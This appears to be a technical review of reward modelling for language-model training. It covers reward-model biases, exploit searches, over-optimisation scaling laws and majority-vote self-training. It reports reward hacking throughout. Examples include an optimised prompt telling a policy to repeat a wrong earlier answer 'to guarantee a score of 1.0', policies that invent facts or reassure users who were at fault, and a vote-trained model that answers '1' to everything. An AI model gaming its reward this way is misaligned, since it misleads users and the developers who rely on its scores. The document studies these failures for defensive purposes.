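How much a response's score should change when the prompt is removed or replaced depends on the trait. A playful tone is recognisable without the prompt, so a reward for tone may reasonably change little. Candid feedback has to fit the plan it criticises. If a warning about four rival cafés scores just as well when the user is opening an online bookshop, the reward model is rewarding bluntness, whether or not the criticism applies.

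### Finding biases that nobody listed

Matched pairs can only test features that someone has thought of. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest others. It reads two responses to the same prompt, with the information that one scored higher, and proposes specific behaviours that might explain the difference. The method then checks each proposal:

1. Another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, changing as little else as possible.
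2. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response.
3. The reward model scores both edited responses. The proposal passes only if the first score rises and the second falls.

He and colleagues trained the explainer further with DPO, using pairs of proposals in which one had passed and the other had failed. On new response pairs, 38% to 48% of its proposals passed in both directions, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. More than half still failed, so each explanation is a guess until the edits confirm it.

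The method found six suspicious preferences in one open reward model using only 50 response pairs. The model gave higher scores for padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details, mentioning related topics, sounding decisive, and giving precise figures for uncertainty. A developer testing only for hedging words would have missed the last preference. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise plain admissions of doubt, but this one scored the same answer higher when it included an invented-sounding "80–90% confidence".

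A preference that passes the check may still be good. Some of the behaviours the method found, such as breaking a procedure into steps, often improve a response, so someone has to decide which ones the trait should reward.

He and colleagues then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of the suspicious features added. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from extra training, and the targeted pairs added 2.5 points. Accuracy on a general test fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

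### Searching for exploits before training

Training will push the model toward high-scoring responses, so a developer should look at some of these responses before training. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The developer samples 64 responses to each of 100 prompts, then reads each prompt's highest-scoring response beside a randomly chosen one. If the highest-scoring responses share a feature unrelated to the trait, such as an opening compliment, training will probably make that feature common.

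Best-of-n rarely finds behaviour that the policy seldom shows, but an instruction can make such behaviour common immediately. Prompt optimisation therefore searches for instructions that raise the reward, without changing the policy's weights.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses GEPA, an optimiser that revises a policy's instructions. The policy answers a batch of tasks under the current instructions. A stronger language model then reads the instructions, responses and scores, and writes a new version. GEPA keeps the new version if it raises the average score on that batch. It picks the next version to revise from those that do best on at least one validation task, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

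In one experiment, researchers gave a policy multiple-choice questions and planted a flaw in the reward. Half of the questions came with a fake earlier conversation in which the assistant had given a wrong answer, and the policy was rewarded for repeating that answer. On the other half, it was rewarded for answering correctly.

The best instructions GEPA found told the policy to look for an earlier answer and repeat it, even if the user asked it to reconsider. One line read, "Repeating the previous answer (even if factually wrong) guarantees a score of 1.0." With these instructions, the proxy reward was 0.86 and the true reward, which counted only correct answers, was 0.40. When the conversation included an earlier wrong answer, the policy repeated it 94% of the time. These figures imply that the policy was right on nearly 80% of the ordinary questions and almost none of those with an earlier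 wrong answer. A developer who tested accuracy only on questions without an earlier conversation would have missed this problem.

An instruction like this is much easier to read than a change in a network's weights. Biddulph and Carroll also trained policies on the same rewards with reinforcement learning and looked for signs of the exploit in the policies' written reasoning. Among policies that used an exploit often, a judge model detected it more reliably in the optimised prompts than in the reasoning. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many responses from the policy as prompt optimisation did.

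The experiment shows that the method can describe a simple flaw in plain language, but not how many unknown flaws it would find. The researchers had planted this flaw, and they told the optimiser to look for exploits because the language models seemed reluctant to suggest any. In two of the three task types, no prompt achieved as high a reward as reinforcement learning did, so training may find exploits that this search misses. The prompt also may not mention bad behaviour that the policy already shows without instructions. In an early version of a word puzzle, the policy was supposed to criticise its own answers but rarely did, so the optimiser didn't need to add instructions discouraging self-criticism.

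### A checklist for a trait reward

People should also rate the trait directly, because a reward model can pass every automated test and still measure something other than what the developer meant. One practical design is to take 200 responses from the policy, half at random and half from the best-of-n winners, and have people rate each one separately for the trait and for overall quality, without seeing its score.

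Raters should judge from a plain description of the trait, not from the rubric, because following the rubric may lead them to repeat its omissions, as the panel did in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. At least two people should rate some of the same responses, since how well they agree is a realistic standard for the reward model. If the reward model's scores match people's ratings on the random responses but not on the highest-scoring ones, training is likely to make the problem worse.

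| Check | Reason to stop and fix the reward |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on at least 400 trait pairs of similar general quality | It is well below the rate at which two people agree |
| Several responses per prompt from the policy itself | Their scores barely differ, or accuracy is much lower than on other responses |
| A judge model's reasons for its correct verdicts | Many of them have nothing to do with the trait |
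| Matched pairs for length, confidence, order and flattery | The score moves when the trait does not |
| Prompts deleted or swapped | The score stays the same although the trait depends on the prompt |
| Lazy responses, such as one fixed answer to every question | They score near the top |
| Explanations of score differences, checked by editing the responses | A feature unrelated to the trait raises the score |
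| Best-of-n winners and optimised prompts | The winners share a trick, or the instructions describe one |
| Human ratings of the trait and of overall quality | Higher scores do not go with more of the trait, or they go with lower quality |

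## How over-optimisation grows with training

A reward model that passes every test before training still has errors, so the developer has to decide how far to train against it. The proxy reward usually rises throughout a run, even after the true reward has started to fall. Human ratings at every stage would reveal the decline, but they cost too much to repeat across many reward models and settings.

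### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a large reward model. Their experiment at OpenAI had four steps:

1. Take a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treat its score as the true reward.
2. Use it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher score.
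3. Fit smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of those labels.
4. Push a policy against each small model, with best-of-n or PPO, and score the results with the large one.

The large model can easily score any number of responses, so the researchers could measure the true reward throughout training. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

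The large model is right by definition, so the design can't show what happens when the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

### The 2022 laws

Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, and wrote d for the square root of that divergence. Their formulas for the gain in true reward are

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

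reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

Here a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

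For best-of-n, the researchers calculated the divergence from n:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This follows from ranking every possible response by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all rank below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning responses. This equals log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), where the average of log u is −1/n.

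Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | n | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Sampling 22,000 responses does no better than sampling 6. The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at 25 responses loses only 6% of the maximum gain.

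*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula for the divergence is an upper bound, which can overestimate the divergence when a policy has few distinct responses. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one scores higher, best-of-44 moves the policy by 2.23 nats, while the formula gives 2.81.

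A developer can estimate a and b for a new reward model by fitting a straight line to the best-of-n gain divided by d, which equals a − b d. If people rate the gain at 0.50 for n = 4 and 0.80 for n = 64, the fitted line has a = 0.77 and b = 0.18, so the gain peaks near n = 260. With only two measurements the estimate is rough, because a small error in either rating changes b a lot.

These estimates don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, which has its own a and b. It also uses far more divergence for the same change in reward, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, whereas best-of-n always samples from the original. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher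 peak.

### What moves the peak

The fall came later with larger reward models. As the parameter count grew, b shrank smoothly, while a barely changed for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n formula, halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak.

Using a larger policy had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

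Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle sooner, but at any given divergence the true reward was the same with or without it. They caution that this result could depend on the training settings.

A more recent experiment with a penalty fits that description. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, using two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the true reward. The true reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers credit to the penalty. By the end, 41% to 66% of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in true reward. In one run, that share was only 7% at step 50. When they cut β from 0.005 to 0.001 in an exploratory run, the true reward fell slightly from its peak, by 0.07 standard deviations.

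Training against rubrics can produce the full rise and fall. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without rubric dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A judge that is lenient by a fixed amount would give higher scores throughout training, so leniency alone can't explain why one judge's score fell as the other's rose.

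Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should help in theory. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the 2022 law for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

Retraining the reward model may also delay over-optimisation only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates restored a reward model's agreement with a stronger expert model, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. That reward model had learned only from the expert's numerical scores. A version that also learned from the expert's written feedback resisted over-optimisation better.

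### Human ratings near the start of the curve

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested a similar law against human judgement. For small movements, they derive

gain in human rating ≈ A d + B d²,

which has the same shape as the best-of-n law. A equals √2 × the correlation between proxy and human ratings × the standard deviation of the human ratings. B depends on whether the items with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than the correlation alone would suggest.

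Two reward models can therefore have the same correlation with human ratings and still produce different curves. Suppose one reward model for playfulness makes small random mistakes on all responses, while another is accurate on ordinary responses but gives its top scores to nonsense. Their correlations could be equal, but selection favours the highest-scoring responses, so the second reward model's curve bends down sooner.

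The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. Including B reduced the average prediction error by 6% to 34% across four sets of ratings, although the smallest improvement could be due to chance.

These tests cover only the first 0.1 nats of divergence, less than the roughly 0.19 nats that even best-of-2 moves a policy. Most of them reweighted existing texts without training anything. In a small DPO experiment, the trained policy's gain on a separate reward model was about half what ideal reweighting would have given at the same divergence.

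### How much room more data buys

Gao and colleagues found that a reward model needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, and that more data beyond that raised the true reward. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data didn't. They couldn't find a clean law for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The attainable gain grows roughly as

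√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence budget, the furthest the policy may move.

The intuition comes from picking the best of many random responses. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 responses is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.51 for the best of 100, 3.24 for the best of 1,000, and 3.85 for the best of 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the last, because the expected maximum grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses.

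Both limits follow from this. A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K responses, so the gain can grow only as √K. The comparisons set a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the quality of any others in this model, so even a perfect reader of the data could do no better than pick the best of those. If σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the exact bound is

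gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can reach this bound to within a constant factor, even when the labels are noisy.

The researchers repeated the 2022 design with newer models to test the effect of M. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each trained model, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward at any n.

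For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M fitted almost as well as √log M, explaining 99.0%, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger models, √log M fitted better when the labels were clean. Growth is slow under either formula, so the choice matters little in practice.

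Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by 40%, and increasing it to 3 million raises it by another 9%. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds at most about 2.3 nats to the budget for movement, since log 10 is about 2.3. A developer whose policy over-optimises early is unlikely to fix the problem by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

Comparisons aimed at a known fault may help more than the law implies. The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without information about the rewards, so it doesn't cover a developer who labels the policy's latest exploits. The law also gives no absolute budget, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The measured peaks are optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to find the best n.

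### Noise, broken correlations and omissions

The formulas describe how the true reward changes but don't explain why it falls. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs when a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best.

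Suppose a judge's playfulness score is the true playfulness plus a random error. If both follow bell curves, with variances of 1 and 0.25 respectively, then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of any lead in the score is real. A response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.6 points more playful, and the other 0.4 comes from selecting responses whose errors raised their scores. Harder selection increases this shortfall, but it also increases true playfulness. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't make the true reward fall, so something else must have caused the decline in their experiments.

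They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy outside the range where the correlation holds. A reward for modesty could fail this way. If the labelled responses contain between zero and two admissions of doubt, and the ones with more are usually better, the reward model may learn that more doubt is always better, because no labelled pair shows that too much is bad. The policy can then hedge every sentence, even those it has good reason to be sure of.

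In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws may break down for stronger ones. Current policies are much more capable than the GPT-3 models they used.

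A reward can also omit something the designer cares about. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in the case of empathy in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in conversation with simulated users, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the reward didn't measure whether that was true.

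The researchers varied the share of validation-seeking users in training from 0% to 50%. They tested the policies on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and the community gives a verdict. The original model told 34% of the posters at fault that they weren't in the wrong. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users. The rate rose nearly as much for posters who explicitly asked for honesty (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

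The trained policies could still tell the two groups of posters apart about as well as before, but they reassured both groups more readily. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy mostly did not detect the change.

KL divergence from the starting policy didn't explain the result, so a developer who monitored only that measure would have missed the problem. At the same divergence, policies trained with more validation-seeking users reassured more of the posters who were at fault. Policies trained without such users changed by at most 3 points, however far they had moved.

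How a policy degrades depends on what its reward model favours. Wang and colleagues used two reward models for reinforcement learning, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented facts about non-existent books, towns and studies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other favoured answers that appeared diligent, and policies trained against it failed to answer 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead.

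Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion didn't increase under either reward model. Responses that followed the suggestion scored about the same as those that didn't, so training didn't favour either kind. An omission in a reward model therefore does most harm when the model also rewards something that tends to accompany the fault. If it only fails to penalise the fault, the behaviour may stay at its original level.

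### DeepSeek-R1's curve

A plot in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows the score from the helpfulness reward model rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. Because of this problem, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only near the end of training.

The scores diverged even though DeepSeek had taken several precautions with this reward model. Its DeepSeek-V3 model judged each pair of responses four times, in random order, and the company kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also matched the lengths of the better and worse responses across the dataset. The reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, so it was far larger than any in the experiments above.

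All 66,000 training pairs came from questions that didn't require reasoning, so the reward model had little chance to learn what good code looks like. The curve therefore seems to reflect a gap in the training data more than a failure to measure helpfulness. It doesn't show whether people found the later responses less helpful, and it can't be used to test the 2022 laws because it doesn't measure KL divergence.

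### Applying the laws to a single trait

The experiments behind both laws used reward models for general response quality, not for a single trait, and neither study used human labels. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, so their law covers only selecting or reweighting sampled responses.

Response quality may peak earlier in training when the reward is for a trait, because most traits are desirable only up to a point. Even if a reward model measured playfulness perfectly, training would still push the policy past the point where the jokes become tiresome, and a larger reward model would not prevent this. As with the risk principle that had no upper limit, the wording of the labelling question could matter more than the reward model's size or data. Asking which response has the better tone for the user, instead of which is more playful, lets labellers mark down responses with too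 many jokes.

The laws also assume that the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. A majority-vote reward changes with the policy, because the policy's own answers determine which answer is rewarded, and accuracy can collapse as a result.

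## What models learn when consistency is rewarded

A majority-vote reward compares a response with the policy's other responses to the same question. It appeals to developers who have plenty of questions but no answers to check the responses against. Most experiments with it use mathematics.

### How the vote works

Each training step has five parts:

1. The policy answers a question many times, usually between 16 and 64.
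2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. The program finds the most common answer.
4. Every response with that answer earns 1, and every other response earns 0.
5. An ordinary algorithm such as GRPO updates the policy, which then votes afresh on the next questions.

The vote adds almost no computation, because reinforcement learning needs the rollouts anyway. It works at first because correct rollouts all give the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to give different answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer wins nearly every vote.

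The trouble starts when the wrong answers coincide too. Suppose two questions each have only one tempting wrong answer, and the policy answers each of them 32 times, with ties broken at random:

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a response is right | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the right answer wins the vote | 87% | 13% |
| Chance that a response is right, a little later in training | 0.7 | 0.3 |
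| Chance that the right answer wins the vote then | 99% | 1% |

A typical group for question A has 19 right responses and 13 wrong ones. The average reward is 19/32, or 0.59, so each right response scores 0.41 above average and each wrong one 0.59 below. For question B, 13 responses are right and 19 are wrong, so training makes the right responses less likely. Each update makes the next vote more lopsided, until the policy always answers A correctly and B incorrectly. Its average accuracy on the two questions is still 0.5 after training, but the chance that two responses to the same question agree has risen from 0.52 to 1.

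The gain therefore depends on how often the leading answer is right. With seven questions like A and three like B, average accuracy would rise from 0.54 to 0.70. If training on each question changed only the answers to that question, it could never do better than a majority vote of the untrained model's answers.

### The convergence proof

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that a policy trained this way converges on its most likely answer. Call that answer y\* and its probability π(y\*). A small training step of size η changes log π(y\*) by about

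η × π(y\*) × (length of the gradient of log π(y\*))².

The full expression also has a term for every other answer, but those terms vanish because those answers earn a reward of 0. What remains can't be negative, so the log-probability of y\* never falls. It also can't rise above 0, the logarithm of 1, so it must converge. The proof concludes that it converges to 0, where the policy gives y\* every time.

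That last step needs more argument because a rising sequence can settle below its ceiling. The paper's theory assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer. Its gradient disappears only when π(y\*) reaches 1. Until then, every step adds at least a minimum amount, so the sequence can't settle below 1.

The proof also assumes that y\* wins every vote, but in question A the leading answer loses 13% of the early votes, and a run of losses could put the other answer ahead. The proof leaves out the KL penalty too. If the leading answer always wins, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives a final probability of 0.80 for question A when β = 1. When β = 0.001, which is more typical for this kind of training, the final probability is indistinguishable from 1.

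The proof considers each question separately, so it predicts a policy that settles on a separate answer for each one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy could earn the reward more easily by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. They offer this as an illustration, but another group had observed very similar behaviour.

### A model that learned to answer "1"

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a majority-vote reward. Each step used 16 questions with 32 rollouts each and a KL coefficient of 0.001. If a response contained no readable answer, it didn't count in the vote. The researchers compared the result with training on the correct answers, using three sets of questions:

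- MATH, with 12,000 problems.
- AIME, with 919 problems from past years of the competition.
- DAPO, with 17,398 problems, mostly from a training website for competitions.

The policies were tested on held-out problems from three competitions. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each dataset. With MATH and AIME, its peak accuracy matched that of training on correct answers, within statistical error.

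With DAPO, the two methods also improved at about the same rate at first. Then, somewhere between steps 400 and 600, the policy trained on votes peaked and began to get worse, while the one trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. The vote-trained policy's peak accuracy was about 75% of the other policy's final accuracy.

As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, the trained model was responding to every question with a few random tokens and the answer "1". When asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, the original model worked through the range of possible squares, while the trained model wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

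Answering "1" to every question is the simplest policy that earns full reward, and shared weights help to explain how training reached it. Learning the most common answer to one question earns reward only on that question, while learning to say "1" earns it on every question, including those the policy has never seen. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new questions pushes the policy towards this general solution.

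A second experiment supports them. When they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without the answers, the policy settled on a single answer for nearly every problem, much as the proof predicts, but it didn't give the same answer to all of them. The training signal disappears once all 32 rollouts agree on a problem, and with only 30 problems, that happens before the policy finds the shortcut. The trained policy was only slightly more accurate than a vote of the original model's answers.

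Problem difficulty seems to matter more than repetition. At 16 questions per step, one pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so accuracy peaked before the policy had seen every problem once. On the easier MATH problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was also stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, and its results on AIME were mixed.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

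- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so a small set of questions with known answers was enough to find the peak. They used 1% of DAPO.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** They let the original model vote once on every question and used those answers throughout training. The policy stayed stable and did about as well as the ordinary method at its best. Under fixed votes, answering "1" pays only on questions where the stored answer happens to be 1.
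- **Using easier questions.** They kept the easiest third of DAPO and trained on it for three full passes without a collapse. The policy did about as well as one trained on the correct answers to the whole dataset. Choosing the questions on which the original model agreed with itself most often, which requires no known answers, worked as well as choosing by accuracy.

The third remedy may only postpone the problem. On the easy questions, the reward quickly climbed to around 0.9, which left little signal for the policy to learn from, good or bad. The researchers say collapse could still happen with longer training.

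### Agreement that outruns accuracy

Most failures are less dramatic than a model that always answers "1". In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems and tracked the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. That share rose much faster under majority voting than under training on the correct answers, and soon reached its limit. Accuracy also levelled off at around step 125 and finished at 22%, up from 7.5% before training.

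Training on the correct answers to the same test problems reached 63%. A policy can partly memorise those answers, so 63% is an upper bound rather than a fair comparison. Still, the gap between the two figures shows how much a policy can get wrong while answering consistently.

The researchers then weakened the updates on questions where the rollouts gave very few different answers, and used the model's confidence to improve the votes. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only about 2 points.

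The starting model matters a lot. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority voting with models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics and science questions. Only the Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved, although a general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got better at science for a while before collapsing towards a single output after 500 steps. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own responses, another method that needs no correct answers, led to collapse in every setting.

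Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. To test this, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either worked reasoning or the final solutions alone. Majority-vote training then improved the model fine-tuned on reasoning but not the one fine-tuned on solutions. An extra 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining increased the benefit of fine-tuning on worked reasoning but couldn't replace it.

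The two fine-tuning sets differed in both content and length, at about 1 billion and 0.27 billion tokens. The researchers consider the difference in length too small to matter beside the 52 billion tokens of pretraining, which did not help when paired with solutions alone. The result means that a developer who runs a short trial of a consistency reward on one model learns little about how another will respond.

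### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Majority-vote training sometimes makes a model more accurate than the original model's majority vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which training raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. The trained model's average single response was also right more often than the original model's majority vote. This couldn't happen if training on each question affected only the answers to that question, so something must have carried over from one question to another.

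Their explanation is that one update combines the gradients of many questions. In their measurements, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

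The effect comes from how gradients add up. If 256 gradients of length 1 all point the same way, their sum has a length of 256, but if their directions are unrelated, the length is only about 16, the square root of 256. The gradients from correct labels share a direction because good reasoning on one problem resembles good reasoning on another. If the gradients from wrong labels share no direction, the correct part of the update grows much faster than the wrong part as the batch gets larger.

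Wilson and colleagues turn this into a formula for misdirection, which is the length of the part of the update that points away from the correct direction, divided by the length of the update that correct labels would give. If all the individual gradients are about equally long, then

misdirection² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Here B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong vote. The average alignment between two questions' gradients is ρ under correct labels, and ρₑ is the same measure for the errors. It is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. With 30% of votes wrong and ρ = 0.02, the formula gives:

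| Questions per batch | Misdirection if the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | Misdirection if the errors are aligned (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

A larger batch nearly removes unrelated errors but barely reduces aligned ones, which have a floor of 0.30 in this example.

In the real gradients of Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment was 0.022 under correct labels on questions where the majority was right. For the voting errors, it was below 0.001, about the same as for a random reward. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error.

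The clearest test kept the number of errors the same and changed only their pattern. On one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct labels, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then measured how closely each reward's expected update matched the correct one. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a negative score means that the update points away from it:

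| Reward | Responses scored wrongly (%) | Match with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Labels reversed by length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Labels reversed at random | 30.8 | 1.04 |
| Labels reversed by length | 31.4 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from sampling error. An ordinary learned reward model, which gives continuous scores, had a match of 0.98. This is reliably below 1, which the researchers attribute to the model giving higher scores to the same kinds of response on every question.

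Training also corrected some wrong majority answers. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update was still set to improve accuracy on 82% of them. Among the hardest problems in MATH-500, which were not used in training, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed.

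According to Wilson and colleagues, a majority vote can stand in for correct answers when three conditions hold:

- The model's mistakes are specific to individual questions.
- The questions are fresh and varied, so that the same mistakes don't build up.
- The votes come from the current policy.

They expect the method to fail where many questions lead to the same misconception. In their survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that correlated errors become more dangerous as rewards rely less on independent evidence.

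The third condition conflicts with one of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies, which was to fix the votes in advance. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as current ones but delivered far less of the correct update. Both findings may be right, since Wilson and colleagues' concerns how much a policy learns from a single step and Shafayat and colleagues' concerns whether it survives a long run. A developer with no correct answers to test against might reasonably prefer fixed votes as the safer option.

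The account covers only the beginning of training. The researchers trained one model for 20 steps, and from step 15 its outputs became sharply more random, a change they did not analyse. Errors from successive steps shared a small common direction and built up slightly faster than they would by chance. The policy trained on correct answers also finished ahead, with a majority-vote accuracy of 84.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the policy trained on votes and 74.7% for the original model.

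Starting in the correct direction doesn't guarantee improvement either. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the five models, the voting update matched the correct one almost perfectly, but Rahman and colleagues trained the same model on votes and saw no benefit.

The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed fits the theory, even though the two papers seem to disagree. A habit of answering "1" is an error that every question shares. While the habit is rare, it loses the votes and gets no reward. If it starts to win on some hard questions, each win makes it more common on all the others, and these errors add up instead of cancelling. The experiment also used small batches of 16 questions. In one of Wilson and colleagues' models, the shared direction of the correct gradients began to dominate only at around 40 to 50 questions, so wrong votes may have cancelled less well in the smaller batches.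 Nobody has tested whether larger batches would have prevented the collapse.

### Reasoning that matches the answer

A consistency reward can also compare parts of a single response. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) began with a problem caused by rewarding only a model's final answer. When they trained a model this way on multiple-choice questions from Chinese legal examinations, accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer also rose, from 7% to 31%.

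In most of the new contradictions, the final answer either included only some of the options accepted in the reasoning or gave a different option from the one the reasoning reached. Rewarding only the final choice does not penalise either kind of contradiction.

The researchers wanted to correct this with a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which has little legal knowledge. The judge reads the reasoning without the final answer and lists the options accepted in it. If the list differs from the final answer, the response loses reward. A small model should be able to do this because recognising a statement such as "option B is invalid" takes no legal knowledge.

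But the judge can compare only what the reasoning states. If the policy discusses a case in general terms and never rules on the options one by one, the judge has nothing to compare with the final answer, and contradictions get through. Training can then favour vague, shallow reasoning, because such reasoning contains little to contradict. Lin and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages:

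1. On 500 questions, a simple text-matching program rewards responses that examine one option at a time, whether or not the answer is right.
2. On the remaining questions, the policy earns reward for correct answers and for agreement between reasoning and answer. The layout reward ends here, so that the policy doesn't cling to a fixed format.

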